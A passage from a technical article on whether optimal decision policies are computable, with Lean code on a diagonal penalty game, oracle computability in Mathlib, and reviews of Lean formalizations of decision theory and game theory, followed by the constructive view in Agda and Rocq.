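def bit : Machine → ℕ
  | .A => 1
  | .B => 0

def check (c : Prog) (k : ℕ) (m : Machine) : Light :=
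  if evaln k c (Encodable.encode c) = none ∧
     evaln (k + 1) c (Encodable.encode c) = some (bit m)
  then .red else .green

def played (h : History) (a : Machine) (i : ℕ) : Machine :=
  ((h.map Prod.fst ++ [a])[i]?).getD a

def penaltyEnv (h : History) (a : Machine) : Light :=
  let (e, k) := Nat.unpair h.length
  check (Denumerable.ofNat Prog e) k (played h a e)

open Classical in
noncomputable def envValue (env : History → Machine → Light) :
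    Policy → ℝ :=
  value (fun h a l => if l = env h a then 1 else 0)
    (fun _ l => if l = .red then -1 else 0) (4 / 5)
```

`check c k m` gives a red light if `c`, run on its own number, first returns a result when the bound rises from `k` to `k + 1`, and that result equals the bit of machine `m`. `played` returns the machine the agent pulled at step `i`. At step $t = \langle e,k\rangle$, `penaltyEnv` checks program $e$ with the bound $k$. Since $e \le \langle e,k\rangle$, the agent has already pulled a machine for that program. `envValue` gives the value of a policy in any deterministic environment, with a penalty of 1 for each red light and $\gamma = 0.8$.

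We can follow the first few steps by hand. Program 0 returns 0, so the agent must pull A at step 0. Program 1 adds 1 to its input and returns 2, so either machine is safe at step 1. Program 2 returns the left half of $2 = \langle 1,0\rangle$, which is 1, so the agent must pull B at step 2. If it pulls A there, the red light comes on at step $\langle 2,2\rangle = 8$.

The main theorem, here without its formal proof, covers every best policy at once:

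```lean
theorem no_computable_best (p : Policy)
    (hp : ∀ q, envValue penaltyEnv q ≤ envValue penaltyEnv p) :
    ¬Computable p
```

The proof assumes that `p` is both best and computable, and goes as follows.

1. Let $h_t$ be the history that `p` has produced before step $t$. It starts as the empty list, and each step appends one machine and one light. The environment is computable, because it uses only `evaln`, arithmetic and list operations. By Mathlib's theorems `Computable.nat_rec` and `Computable.list_concat`, the function $t \mapsto h_t$ is computable, and so is $t \mapsto$ `bit (p h_t)`.
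2. By `exists_code`, some program $d$ returns the agent's bit for step $e$ on every input $e$. Take $e$ to be the number of $d$ itself. Since $d$ halts on $e$, there is a $k$ such that `evaln` first succeeds with the bound $k+1$. At step $t = \langle e,k\rangle$ the light turns red, so `p` is worth at most $-0.8^t$.
3. The penalty-free policy is worth 0, which contradicts the assumption that `p` is best.

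Most of the formal work is connecting these steps to `value`, which averages over lights and sums an infinite series. All probabilities are 0 or 1, so an induction shows that only the history that actually occurs contributes to the average. The proof also has to show that the series converges, because Mathlib gives a divergent series the value 0, which is the best possible value in this game.

The theorem applies to the agent in one line, because `agent_spec` supplies the hypothesis. If `hc` is the proof that the value is continuous, then

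```lean
theorem agent_not_computable (hc : Continuous (envValue penaltyEnv)) :
    ¬Computable (agent (envValue penaltyEnv) hc) :=
  no_computable_best _ (agent_spec _ _)
```

Lean can thus prove that the chosen policy is incomputable even though it can't prove which policy `Classical.choose` returns.

The proof does not use `halting_problem`, which is usually applied through a reduction that turns questions about halting into questions about the object at hand. Mathlib's *Strong reducibility and degrees* defines the version in which a computable function translates each question into a single new one. No reduction from the halting problem can work for all best policies in the penalty game, because some of them cannot be used to decide which programs halt. A reduction does work for the policy that prefers A whenever both machines are safe. Given a program $c$, one can write a program that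 ignores its input, runs $c$ on 0 and then returns 1. The policy pulls B for the new program exactly when $c$ halts on 0.

Computable policies can come as close to the best value as one likes, and one program covers every degree of accuracy:

```lean
def nearBest (n : ℕ) (h : History) : Machine :=
  if evaln (4 * n + 8) (Denumerable.ofNat Prog h.length) h.length = some 0
  then .A else .B

theorem nearBest_computable : Computable₂ nearBest

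theorem nearBest_spec (n : ℕ) (q : Policy) :
    envValue penaltyEnv q ≤ envValue penaltyEnv (nearBest n) + (1 / 2) ^ n
```

`Computable₂` is `Computable` for functions of two arguments. To see why `nearBest_spec` holds, let $K = 4n+8$. If program $e$ returns a result under the bound $K$, the policy avoids it. Any remaining penalty comes at some step $\langle e,k\rangle$ with $k \ge K$, and therefore at step $K$ or later. The total loss is at most

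$$\sum_{t=K}^{\infty} 0.8^t = 5 \cdot 0.8^{4n+8} < 2^{-n},$$

since $0.8^8 < 1/5$ and $0.8^4 < 1/2$. For $n = 10$ the policy is within about 0.001 of the best value. It pulls B from step 48 onwards, because `evaln` gives up at once when the input is as large as the bound.

The formula for $K$ is specific to $\gamma = 0.8$. If the discount weight were an input given as a fraction, the program could try $K = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ until $\gamma^K/(1-\gamma) \le 2^{-n}$, and `Computable.find` would show that this search is computable.

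### One program for many problems

To make a claim about a method for finding best policies, one has to specify how the method takes the problem as input. A natural choice of input is a program that computes the environment. The method is then a function from `Prog` to policies or, to avoid the uncountable output type, a two-argument function `F : Prog → History → Machine`.

If `F` had to solve every computable environment, `no_computable_best` would already rule it out, because the penalty game is such an environment. The failure remains when every problem in the family has a computable best policy:

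```lean
def singleEnv (c : Prog) (h : History) (a : Machine) : Light :=
  check c h.length (played h a 0)

theorem each_has_best (c : Prog) : ∃ p : Policy, Computable p ∧
    ∀ q, envValue (singleEnv c) q ≤ envValue (singleEnv c) p

theorem no_uniform_best : ¬∃ F : Prog → History → Machine, Computable₂ F ∧
    ∀ c q, envValue (singleEnv c) q ≤ envValue (singleEnv c) (F c)
```

In `singleEnv c`, only the first pull matters, and it must differ from what `c` returns on its own number. If `c` returns 1, always pulling B is best; otherwise, always pulling A is best. Both policies are constant and therefore computable, which proves `each_has_best`.

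The proof of `no_uniform_best` uses the same diagonal argument as the proof for the choice between two options. If `F` existed, some program $d$ would return the bit of `F d []` when run on its own number, so `F d` would start with the one machine that leads to a penalty in `singleEnv d`.

Mathlib's theorem `smn` provides a computable function that fixes the first argument of a two-argument program. Given a program for `singleEnv`, this function converts each `c`, which is not itself a program for the environment, into a program for `singleEnv c`. A method that solved environments from their programs would therefore yield an `F` of the kind that has been ruled out.

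Real parameters need the same treatment. In the slot-machine problem with endless pulls, the best opening switches from B to A at $\gamma = 0.4$, and no method can find the best opening from approximations to $\gamma$ alone. If the method instead receives a program that returns a fraction within $2^{-n}$ of $\gamma$ for each $n$, it can read the program's text as well as run it. Reading the text doesn't help, because Kleene's second recursion theorem (`fixed_point₂` in Mathlib) lets a program use its own code.

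Suppose a computable `F` mapped each such program to a best first pull. Let $c$ be a program that, on input $n$, runs `F` on $c$ itself for $n$ steps. Until `F` halts, $c$ returns 0.4. If `F` halts at step $k$ with output A, then $c$ returns $0.4 - 2^{-k}/10$ from then on, and if the output is B, it returns $0.4 + 2^{-k}/10$. The earlier outputs of $c$ are still accurate enough, so $c$ represents a definite $\gamma$, and the output of `F` is wrong for that $\gamma$.

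No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program computes a best policy for the slot machines with $\gamma = 0.8$. This follows from Rice's theorem, `ComputablePred.rice` in Mathlib, because `rule` computes a best policy and a program that never halts does not. The same question is trivially decidable for the penalty game, because no program computes a best policy there.

### A true `Computable` may name no program

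`Computable` states that a program exists, and Mathlib's logic is classical, so a proof need not identify the program. For any statement `P` whatsoever, Lean accepts the following:

```lean
open Classical in
example (P : Prop) :
    Computable fun _ : History => if P then Machine.A else Machine.B :=
  Computable.const _
```

`P` could be the Riemann hypothesis. The policy always pulls A or always pulls B, and both constant policies are computable, but nobody knows which one it is.

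Mathlib's *The partial recursive functions* gives two versions of the theorem that every constant partial function is partial recursive. `Decidable.Partrec.const'` requires a procedure that decides whether the constant value is defined. `Partrec.const'` needs no such procedure, because by classical logic the value is either defined or not, and there is a program for each case.

Functions on finite types are computable, like constants, because a program can store all their values in a lookup table. In Mathlib, `Primrec.dom_finite` is the theorem that every function from a finite type to a coded type is primitive recursive. An agent that plays a fixed finite number of rounds is therefore always `Computable`, even if the probabilities are incomputable real numbers and `Classical.choose` breaks all the ties. For ten pulls the table has 349,525 rows, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to fill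 them in.

The same device easily shows that for every continuous `v : Policy → ℝ` and every $\varepsilon > 0$, some computable policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The proof takes `agent v hv`, keeps its instructions for all histories shorter than some large $n$, and replaces the rest with B. The result is computable because it is a finite table with a default, and its value is close enough because `v` is continuous. The theorem holds even if no program can approximate `v`, so it can't provide a method for finding that policy. `nearBest` is more useful because its definition is a program that takes the accuracy as an input.

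The same problem arises on an infinite domain. Suppose a policy pulls A after a history of length $t$ if the decimal expansion of $\pi$ contains $t$ sevens in a row, and pulls B otherwise. If there are runs of every length, the policy always pulls A. If not, there is a longest run, and the policy pulls A up to that length and B afterwards. Either way, a short program computes the policy, but this doesn't tell us which program to run.

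A stronger certificate is a particular `c : Nat.Partrec.Code` together with a proof that `c.eval` agrees with the policy on codes. The code must be explicit, because `Classical.choose` can also produce one from `exists_code`. Mathlib's theorems don't always make it easy to find such a code. In the Lean community forum discussion *Oracle Computability Theory* (Park 2026), Edwin Park observed that the construction behind a theorem such as "this loop over a list is primitive recursive" exists only inside the proof. Park's library defines the code first and then proves what it does. Carneiro replied that Mathlib's earliest proofs could not work this way because the library defines `Code` only near its end.

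### Computability relative to an oracle

Stating how incomputable a best policy is requires programs that can consult an oracle, which Mathlib now has. Mathlib's *Oracle computability* defines `Nat.RecursiveIn O` with the constructors of `Nat.Partrec` and one more, which admits every function in the set `O`. `ComputableIn O f` is the corresponding notion for total functions between coded types. With an empty set of oracles, the definition reduces to `Partrec`.

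A halting oracle suffices for the penalty game:

```lean
open Classical in
noncomputable def haltOracle : ℕ →. ℕ := fun n =>
  Part.some (if ((Denumerable.ofNat Prog n).eval n).Dom then 1 else 0)

theorem best_from_halting : ∃ p : Policy, ComputableIn {haltOracle} p ∧
    ∀ q, envValue penaltyEnv q ≤ envValue penaltyEnv p
```

The policy must run program $e$ only if the oracle shows that it halts. A conditional built from `prec` in the obvious way evaluates both branches, so it would run the program even when it never halts. Carneiro instead chooses between codes, which are numbers, and runs only the chosen one. Here the policy chooses program $e$ if it halts and program 0 otherwise, runs the chosen program on $e$, and pulls A if the result is 0 and B for any other result.

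The oracle must also return an answer for programs that run forever. Mathlib accepts partial functions as oracles, such as one that returns 1 if program $n$ halts on $n$ and is undefined otherwise. That function is partial recursive, so by Mathlib's theorem `partrec_of_oracle` it adds no computational power. A version of `best_from_halting` with this oracle would be false.

Partial oracles also caused a dispute about Turing degrees, which group functions that can compute one another. Mathlib's *Turing degrees* defines `TuringReducible f g` as `RecursiveIn {g} f` and defines degrees on partial functions. In February 2026 Park objected that Turing reducibility is a relation between total functions, and that allowing partial ones gives a different degree structure. Tanner Duve agreed, but preferred to rename the general relation and recover the standard one by restricting it to total functions.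 Carneiro wanted to keep the general definition because it would be much harder to obtain from a narrower one. A copy of the documentation from April 2026 still defined degrees on partial functions. A theorem about a policy's Turing degree in the usual sense therefore needs an explicit restriction to total functions.

Stating the sharper result, that some best policy is low, also requires a numbering of the oracle programs, because lowness is defined in terms of the halting problem for programs that consult the policy. Duve and Park each described such a numbering in the discussion, and Park had used one outside Mathlib to formalize the Kleene–Post theorem, a basic result on Turing degrees.

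Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, develops a theory of agents relative to an oracle $A$, which represents the answers available to the agent. $\mathcal{C}(A)$ is the class of yes-or-no problems about natural numbers that some program with access to $A$ decides. The agent may rewrite its problem-solving program, its tests and the procedure that does the rewriting. Lu shows that if every rewriting step is computable from $A$ and the whole process always ends with an answer, then the problem it solves lies in $\mathcal{C}(A)$, because a single program with access to $A$ can store the agent's complete state as data and simulate each step in turn. Together with `no_computable_best`, this implies that no program can learn to play the penalty game perfectly by rewriting itself, unless it gets incomputable information from outside.

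Lu also distinguishes the existence of a program from a way to find it. In one example, a learner has to discover a secret three-bit rule $\theta$ by asking a teacher about numbers. For a number $x$, the teacher adds the digits that $\theta$ selects from the last three binary digits of $x$ and gives the sum modulo 2. For each $\theta$ there is a program with the three bits written into it, but the learner doesn't know which program to use. Suppose $\theta$ selects the two lowest digits. The questions 3, 5 and 6 get the answers 0, 1 and 1. A rule that selects only the highest of the three digits gives the same answers but disagrees on 1. If the learner asks about 1 instead of 6, the three answers determine $\theta$, and the learner no longer needs the teacher.

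To know when it can stop, the learner needs a finite set of questions that separates all the candidate rules. Lu proves that no algorithm with access to $A$ can produce such a set for every finite list of total candidate programs, even if the list has only two members. One candidate always returns 0, and the other returns 1 on input $t$ if a given program with access to $A$ halts within $t$ steps, and 0 otherwise. If the program halts, a separating set must contain an input on which the candidates differ, so an algorithm for finding these sets would decide the halting problem for programs with access to $A$. As with `singleEnv`, a finite answer exists in each case, but no single algorithm can find it in all cases.

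Lu's Lean files, written for Lean 4.34.1, contain no unfinished proofs and use no axioms beyond Lean's usual three. They link a syntax for oracle programs to Mathlib's relative recursion, and cover simulating self-rewriting processes and combining several oracles. They also prove that finitely many observations can never show whether an oracle is computable, because any finite record of its answers is consistent with both a computable oracle and one as strong as the halting problem.

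The formalization is incomplete. For the separating sets, the files verify how such a set could be used to answer a halting question, but not the full impossibility theorem. Lu also lists the correspondence with standard oracle machines and the relativized limit lemma as open. That lemma characterises the problems an agent can solve if it may revise each answer finitely often without announcing which one is final. A separate check in the project fails while any statement in the paper lacks a formal proof.

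## What have published Lean formalizations of decision theory done?

Published Lean work on decision theory mostly compares options or proves that a good option exists, and neither task requires a program that finds one. An optimal policy can enter Lean code as a predicate, as a term selected by choice, or as a function that runs. In the notation of the slot-machine problem, one could write:

```lean
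def IsBest (v : Policy → ℝ) (p : Policy) : Prop := ∀ q, v q ≤ v p

structure BestPolicy (v : Policy → ℝ) where
  policy : Policy
  isBest : IsBest v policy
```

The predicate `IsBest` defines a best policy without supplying one. The earlier definition `agent` applies choice to a proof that some policy satisfies this predicate. An element of `BestPolicy v` contains a policy as data, so if the element is built from an explicit program such as `rule`, its policy runs.

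### Utility functions built from preferences

The standard theorem in this field, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derives a utility function from an agent's preferences. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) formalizes it in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The proof also shows where a Lean version would need choice and whether it could use an algorithm instead.

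A *lottery* assigns probabilities to finitely many outcomes. Write $p \succsim q$ if the agent likes $p$ at least as much as $q$, $p \succ q$ if it likes $p$ strictly more, and $p \sim q$ if it is indifferent. The theorem assumes three things:

- The agent can compare any two lotteries, and its comparisons are transitive.
- If $p \succ q \succ r$, some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is better than $q$ and another is worse (continuity).
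- Mixing $p$ and $q$ with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers (independence).

Under these conditions there is a utility function $u$ on outcomes such that $p \succsim q$ exactly when the expected utility of $p$ is at least that of $q$. The function is unique up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.

In the proof, $b$ is a best outcome and $w$ is a worst outcome. If the agent is indifferent between them, $u = 0$ works. Otherwise, outcomes that tie with $b$ get utility 1, and outcomes that tie with $w$ get 0. For an outcome $x$ strictly between them, let $\alpha_x$ be the greatest lower bound of the probabilities $\alpha$ for which "$b$ with probability $\alpha$, otherwise $w$" is better than $x$. If the mixture at $\alpha_x$ were better than $x$, then by continuity the mixture at some slightly smaller probability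 would also be better. If it were worse, the mixture at some slightly larger probability would also be worse. In either case, $\alpha_x$ would not be the greatest lower bound. The agent is therefore indifferent between $x$ and the mixture, and we set $u(x) = \alpha_x$. By independence, we can replace every outcome in a lottery with its mixture of $b$ and $w$, which gives a single mixture with probability $\sum_x p(x)\,u(x)$ of $b$. The agent therefore prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

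A preference relation with values in `Prop` doesn't supply answers that a program could use, so a direct translation of the proof takes $b$, $w$ and each $\alpha_x$ from `Classical.choose` and must be marked `noncomputable`. The values of $u$ still don't depend on what `Classical.choose` returns, because each $\alpha_x$ is unique and tied best outcomes are interchangeable.

An algorithm can also compute $u$ if the agent answers questions about its preferences. Suppose a chess player is indifferent between a draw and a 60% chance of winning, with a loss otherwise. The player prefers the draw to a 1/2 chance of winning, prefers the gamble at 3/4 and 5/8, and prefers the draw again at 9/16. These four answers place the utility of a draw between 9/16 and 5/8, and each further question halves the interval.

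Approximate probabilities aren't enough, as with the discount weight in the slot-machine problem, because the player's answer changes at exactly 0.6. An executable version therefore needs lotteries with rational probabilities, even if the theorem allows real ones.

### How a definition can gain a mark or lose its meaning

Computing an expected utility takes only multiplication and addition, but a small change in the definition can make the mark necessary:

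```lean
variable {X : Type} [Fintype X]

abbrev Lottery (X : Type) [Fintype X] :=
  {p : X → ℝ // (∀ x, 0 ≤ p x) ∧ ∑ x, p x = 1}

def eu (p : Lottery X) (u : X → ℝ) : ℝ :=
  ∑ x, p.1 x * u x

noncomputable def euFiltered (p : Lottery X) (u : X → ℝ) : ℝ :=
  ∑ x with p.1 x ≠ 0, p.1 x * u x
```

The two functions are equal because outcomes with probability 0 contribute nothing. Mathlib represents real numbers by sequences of fractions, which a program can add and multiply term by term. But `euFiltered` first tests whether each probability equals 0, and Mathlib decides this for real numbers only by classical choice.

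The type of a definition may also promise too little. A function that turns a preference relation into a utility function could have this type:

```lean
def utilityOf (pref : Lottery X → Lottery X → Prop) : X → ℝ :=
  fun _ => 0
```

This placeholder ignores the preferences and gives every outcome utility 0, yet Lean accepts it. To exclude it, the author can require the function to return a utility function together with a proof that it represents the preferences:

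```lean
{u : X → ℝ // ∀ p q, pref p q ↔ eu q u ≤ eu p u}
```

The placeholder then fails unless the agent is indifferent between all lotteries.

A mistake in the axioms can go unnoticed for longer. Suppose the author states continuity for all $p \succsim q \succsim r$ with $p \succ r$, so that $q$ may tie with $p$. When $q = p$, the axiom requires some mixture of $p$ and $r$ to be better than $p$, but independence makes every such mixture worse than $p$. So only agents with no strict preferences satisfy the axioms. Lean would accept a proof of the representation theorem, but the theorem would cover only agents whose preferences are represented by $u = 0$. An author can guard against this by proving that the preferences of an ordinary expected-utility maximizer satisfy the axioms.

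### Satisficing and an integral defined by cases

Li, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Quantifying Bounded Rationality*, formalize an alternative to maximization in about 800 lines of Lean. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people *satisfice*, which means that they set a threshold and accept any option that meets it. Li and colleagues model this with utility functions that are close to 0 up to a threshold $x_0$ and close to 1 above it. For a probability distribution $F$ on an interval $[a,b]$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, they define a "robust integral" with three cases:

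- If $u$ is exactly 0 up to $x_0$ and exactly 1 above it, the integral is $1 - F(x_0)$, the probability of an outcome above the threshold.
- If $u$ is only within $\varepsilon$ of such a function, and $\varepsilon > 0$, the integral is $1 - F(x_0) + \varepsilon(b-a)$.
- For any other $u$, it is 0.

A direct translation into Lean uses choice twice, to decide which case applies and to obtain $x_0$ from the statement that a threshold exists. Li and colleagues list classical reasoning among their techniques, and also say that formal verification helps with the computational implementation of theoretical results. However, this integral can jump when the utility function changes slightly, so no program can compute it from approximations to the function's values. For example, on the interval $[0,10]$ with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a utility function that is 0 up to 3 and $h$ above 3, the integral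 is $1 - F(3)$ if $h = 1$, but larger by 2 if $h$ is slightly below 1.

Li and colleagues prove that the threshold is unique if $\varepsilon < 1/2$. If there were two thresholds $x_1 < x_2$, the utility at a point between them would have to be at least $1 - \varepsilon$ and at most $\varepsilon$, which is impossible. With $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the constant function 1/2 is within 1/2 of a step at any threshold. The definition allows $\varepsilon = 1/2$, so the value of the integral may depend on which threshold `Classical.choose` returns.

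The condition $\varepsilon < 1/2$ also excludes every continuous utility function, because a continuous function can't get from near 0 to near 1 without passing through 1/2. One of the paper's examples is a consumer whose utility is 0.05 for quality below 6 and 0.95 for quality above 7, with a piecewise linear transition. Li and colleagues treat this function as within 0.1 of a step at 6.5 and calculate the integral as $1 - F(6.5) + 1$. But if the transition is continuous, the utility is 0.5 somewhere, which is 0.5 away from both 0 and 1, so the integral is 0 by their definition. The example is in the paper's prose. Applying a Lean theorem about approximate steps to it would require proving that the function is within 0.1 of a step, and that proof would fail.

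The robust integral also differs from expected utility where the definition applies. In another of their examples, on $[0,10]$ with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the utility is 0.2 up to 3 and 0.8 above 3. If half the probability lies above 3, the expected utility is 0.5, but the robust integral is 2.5, more than the utility of any outcome. The extra 2 is the same for every distribution, so comparisons between distributions depend only on how much probability lies above 3, as one would expect for a satisficer. But for an ordinary utility function such as $u(x) = x/10$, every distribution has integral 0, so they all tie. A theorem about maximizing the robust integral is therefore about meeting thresholds and doesn't extend to expected utility in general.

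The paper's main concept, a flexible form of stochastic dominance, is a predicate in Lean that compares two distributions. A satisficing agent would also need a rule for searching through its options until it finds one that is good enough.

### Equilibria and research papers in economics

*Game Theory Formalization in Lean*, an entry in Lean's package index, Reservoir, describes a Lean proof that Nash equilibria exist. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. Strategies may be random, as in Matching Pennies, where the only equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin. The proof relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a disc or higher-dimensional ball to itself leaves at least one point in place.

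The usual combinatorial proof of Brouwer's theorem contains an algorithm. In the case of a triangle, one divides the triangle into many small ones and gives each corner one of three colours according to the direction the map moves it. One then walks between small triangles, crossing only edges whose ends have two particular colours. Each small triangle has at most two such edges, so the walk never branches, and a suitable starting edge on the boundary leads to a triangle with all three colours, where the map barely moves the points. Herbert Scarf turned arguments of this kind into a method for approximating fixed points. To get an exact fixed point, the proof takes finer and finer divisions and uses compactness to show that a limit exists. As in the proof that a best policy exists, this step doesn't provide a method for finding the limit.

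The Lean package defines a graph, `ScarfPath.graph`, and its documentation says that `Primitive.Trace.nonempty` supplies "a classical terminal trace". By Lean's naming conventions, a theorem with that name proves that a completed walk exists, which is weaker than returning the walk as data. The package's `AxiomAudit` module prints the axioms behind the main results. Readers can use it to check that the proofs don't rest on an unproved assumption, but a list of axioms can't show whether an equilibrium is computable.

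*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) uses language models to translate research papers in economics and computation into Lean. Lean checks the proofs, and people check that the formal statements match the original ones. The public repository contains eleven complete papers and three partial ones. Its shared library includes Markov decision processes, argmax principles and "finite-search certificates". In general, a certificate of this kind lets any program propose a best option, and Lean then checks that no alternative does better. Garg also lists explicit assumptions about external solvers. The conclusion of a theorem with such an assumption holds if the solver is correct, but the proof doesn't provide the solver.

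Garg considers the translation from paper to Lean the step where errors are most likely. Each formalized paper therefore has a short file containing only its definitions and theorem statements. One language model translates the Lean statements back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and another compares the result with the original. Garg warns that the models may make the same mistakes because they all currently run within one system. The reports also record changes to the mathematics. In one paper, a strict inequality turned out to depend on an implicit assumption that certain success probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

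According to Reservoir, the repository aims to let readers understand what a completed folder proves without reading all the Lean code. For claims about algorithms, readers should check whether the original claim includes a method when the Lean statement is only that a solution exists.

Two of the three partial papers, on auctions and on fair division, are largely finished except for results that need a library of computational complexity. Garg plans to take these from CSLib, a Lean library for computer science, once they are available. They matter for auctions because a computable problem can still take too long to solve. If each bidder wants one particular bundle of goods, a program can find the most valuable set of compatible bids by trying every set. Lean accepts such a program without the `noncomputable` mark, but with 60 bidders it would have to try $2^{60}$ sets, about $10^{18}$.

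### Bellman operators over real and floating-point numbers

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, describe a framework for defining, running and verifying neural networks in Lean. It also covers reinforcement learning, which they specify with Markov decision processes and Bellman-style operators. In a Markov decision process, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. For an agent that picks the best action, the Bellman operator turns an estimate $V$ of each state's value into a new one:

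$$(TV)(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big].$$

Here $r$ is the expected reward, $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Each application of $T$ multiplies the largest error in the estimate by at most $\gamma$. Suppose there is one state, action A always gives a reward of 4, action B always gives a reward of 2.5, and $\gamma = 0.8$. Starting from 0, the estimates are 4, 7.2, 9.76 and so on, approaching 20.

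The operator uses the maximum over actions but doesn't return the action that attains it. Getting an agent from the final values requires an argmax in each state and a rule for breaking ties.

George and colleagues let the same definition use different kinds of numbers. With exact real numbers it is suitable for proofs, and with finite-precision numbers it runs. However, a theorem about the real-number version doesn't automatically apply to the finite-precision one. Suppose option A pays 0.1 and then 0.2 without discounting, while option B pays 0.3 at once. With real numbers they tie, but in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic $0.1 + 0.2$ comes out slightly larger than 0.3, so a program chooses A. The error is harmless here, but in a longer calculation one needs a bound on the rounding errors to know how far the program's choice can fall short of the best. TorchLean provides a model of rounding and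 interval arithmetic for finding such bounds. It treats GPU code as an external interface that Lean has not verified.

### When an argmax must be measurable

In many decision problems, observations are real-valued, so a policy must be *measurable*, a requirement that doesn't arise for red and green lights. Roughly, this means that the set of observations after which the policy picks a given group of actions has a well-defined probability. Otherwise the policy's expected reward may be undefined. Measurability matters for *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Many bandit algorithms score each option using past payoffs and take the one with the highest score.

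With finitely many options, one might worry that `Classical.choose` breaks ties so erratically that the policy isn't measurable. The worry is unfounded if one applies choice separately to each observation:

```lean
noncomputable def greedy {Ω : Type} (score : Ω → Machine → ℝ) (x : Ω) :
    Machine :=
  Classical.choose (Finite.exists_max (score x))
```

The result depends only on which machines have the highest score, by the earlier theorem `choose_congr`. With two machines, the highest score can belong to A alone, B alone, or both. If the scores are measurable, each of these cases corresponds to a measurable set of observations, so `greedy` is measurable too.

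This argument fails if one uses choice to select the whole policy at once. The existence statement must then include measurability, since otherwise `Classical.choose_spec` doesn't guarantee that the chosen policy is measurable.

It also fails for infinitely many actions, even if one applies choice to each observation separately. Let the observation $x$ and the action $a$ both lie between 0 and 1, and let the reward be

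$$-\,|a - x/3| \cdot |a - 1 + x/3|.$$

The best actions are $x/3$ and $1 - x/3$. Each observation $x$ has a different pair of best actions, so `Classical.choose` need not pick the same one of these two expressions for every $x$. In some of Carneiro's models of Lean, it picks $x/3$ on a set of observations that isn't measurable. If $x is uniformly distributed, the average action is then undefined, and Mathlib's integral returns its default value of 0. Any measurable policy that always picks one of the two best actions has an average between 1/6 and 5/6.

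Always choosing the smallest best action solves the problem, and here gives $x/3$. This rule works whenever actions are numbers from 0 to 1 and the reward is continuous in the action and measurable in the observation. The smallest best action is at most $c$ exactly when the highest reward from actions up to $c$ equals the highest reward overall. Both maxima are measurable because a continuous function's values at the rational numbers in an interval determine its maximum there. A Lean author can therefore prove this policy measurable, although finding the smallest best action may still require deciding whether two real numbers are equal.

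## What happens to the same definition in Agda and Rocq?

Agda and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants based on type theory, like Lean, but neither includes an axiom of choice unless the user adds one. Without added axioms, the theorem that a best policy exists can't be proved in either system, so a user can't complete the definition of `agent`. Agda still accepts the line that names a best policy, but Rocq rejects it.

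### Agda: existence as a pair

Agda is based on Martin-Löf type theory, which Per Martin-Löf designed for constructive mathematics. Sanders (2017) explains in *To Be or Not to Be Constructive* that, in the logic behind such systems, "there exists x" means that someone has given an algorithm to compute x. An existence proof in Agda normally pairs an object with a proof that it has the required property.

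```agda
data Machine : Set where A B : Machine
data Light : Set where green red : Light

History = List (Machine × Light)
Policy  = History → Machine

IsBest : (Policy → ℝ) → Policy → Set
IsBest v p = ∀ q → v q ≤ v p

agent : (v : Policy → ℝ) → Σ Policy (IsBest v) → Policy
agent v (p , _) = p
```

`Set` is Agda's name for what Lean calls `Type`, and `ℝ` stands for real numbers represented by fractions that approximate them with known error bounds. `Σ Policy (IsBest v)` is Agda's counterpart of the Lean structure `BestPolicy v`, and `agent` returns the policy from the pair.

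What is missing is a way to produce the pair for an arbitrary utility function:

```agda
exists-best : (v : Policy → ℝ) → UniformlyContinuous v →
              Σ Policy (IsBest v)
exists-best v uc = ?
```

A proof of `UniformlyContinuous v` gives, for each $n$, a number of histories such that any two policies agreeing on them have values within $2^{-n}$ of each other. The bound that showed the value is continuous also shows that discounted sums of bounded rewards have this property. The question mark is a hole for the user to fill, but no Agda term can fill it without axioms.

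The penalty game shows why. Its utility function is an ordinary Agda definition, because the environment only has to run programs for a limited number of steps. If someone filled the hole, `exists-best` would return a pair for this game, and Agda could evaluate the pair's policy at any history to get `A` or `B`. That would give us a program that computes a best policy for the penalty game, but no such program exists.

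The difficulty arises with just two options, with utilities $x$ and $y$. Choosing the better one requires a proof of `(x ≤ y) ⊎ (y ≤ x)`, where `⊎` is Agda's "or". Such a proof contains a bit that identifies which side it proves. Take any infinite sequence of bits with at most one 1. Let $x$ be $2^{-n}$ if the 1 is at an even position $n$, and 0 otherwise. Define $y$ the same way for odd positions. If $x \le y$, there is no 1 at an even position, and if $y \le x$, there is none at an odd position. A function that compared any two real numbers would therefore always identify a half of the sequence, the even or the odd positions, that contains no 1. But if the sequence is all zeros, no finite part of it is enough to rule out a 1 in either half. Constructive mathematicians call the statement that every such sequence has a half with no 1 the *lesser limited principle of omniscience*, or LLPO.

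### Why a maximum requires weak König's lemma

LLPO is enough to settle one comparison, but defining a policy requires infinitely many. The missing theorem is exactly as strong as weak König's lemma, the statement that every infinite tree of bit strings has an infinite path. Hajime Ishihara proved in 1990 that the lemma is equivalent to every uniformly continuous function on a compact metric space attaining its minimum. He worked in Errett Bishop's constructive mathematics, which freely uses the axiom of choice for countable families. Kawai (2026), in *The strength of the minimum principle in constructive reverse mathematics*, proves the equivalence in a much weaker system, so the result doesn't depend on hidden uses of choice.

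In one direction, Kawai turns a tree into a function, much as the penalty game turns Kleene's tree into a decision problem. With the sign changed to suit a maximizer, the argument goes as follows. Let $T$ be an infinite tree, and give each infinite sequence of bits $\alpha$ the value

$$V(\alpha) = -\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} 2^{-i}\,\chi_i(\alpha),$$

where $\chi_i(\alpha)$ is 1 if the first $i$ bits of $\alpha$ form a string outside $T$, and 0 otherwise.

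1. $V$ is a discounted sum of penalties, so it is uniformly continuous.
2. Since $T$ is infinite, it contains a string of each length $n$, along with all the beginnings of that string. Any continuation of the string has a value of at least $-2^{-n}$. So the least upper bound of $V$ is 0.
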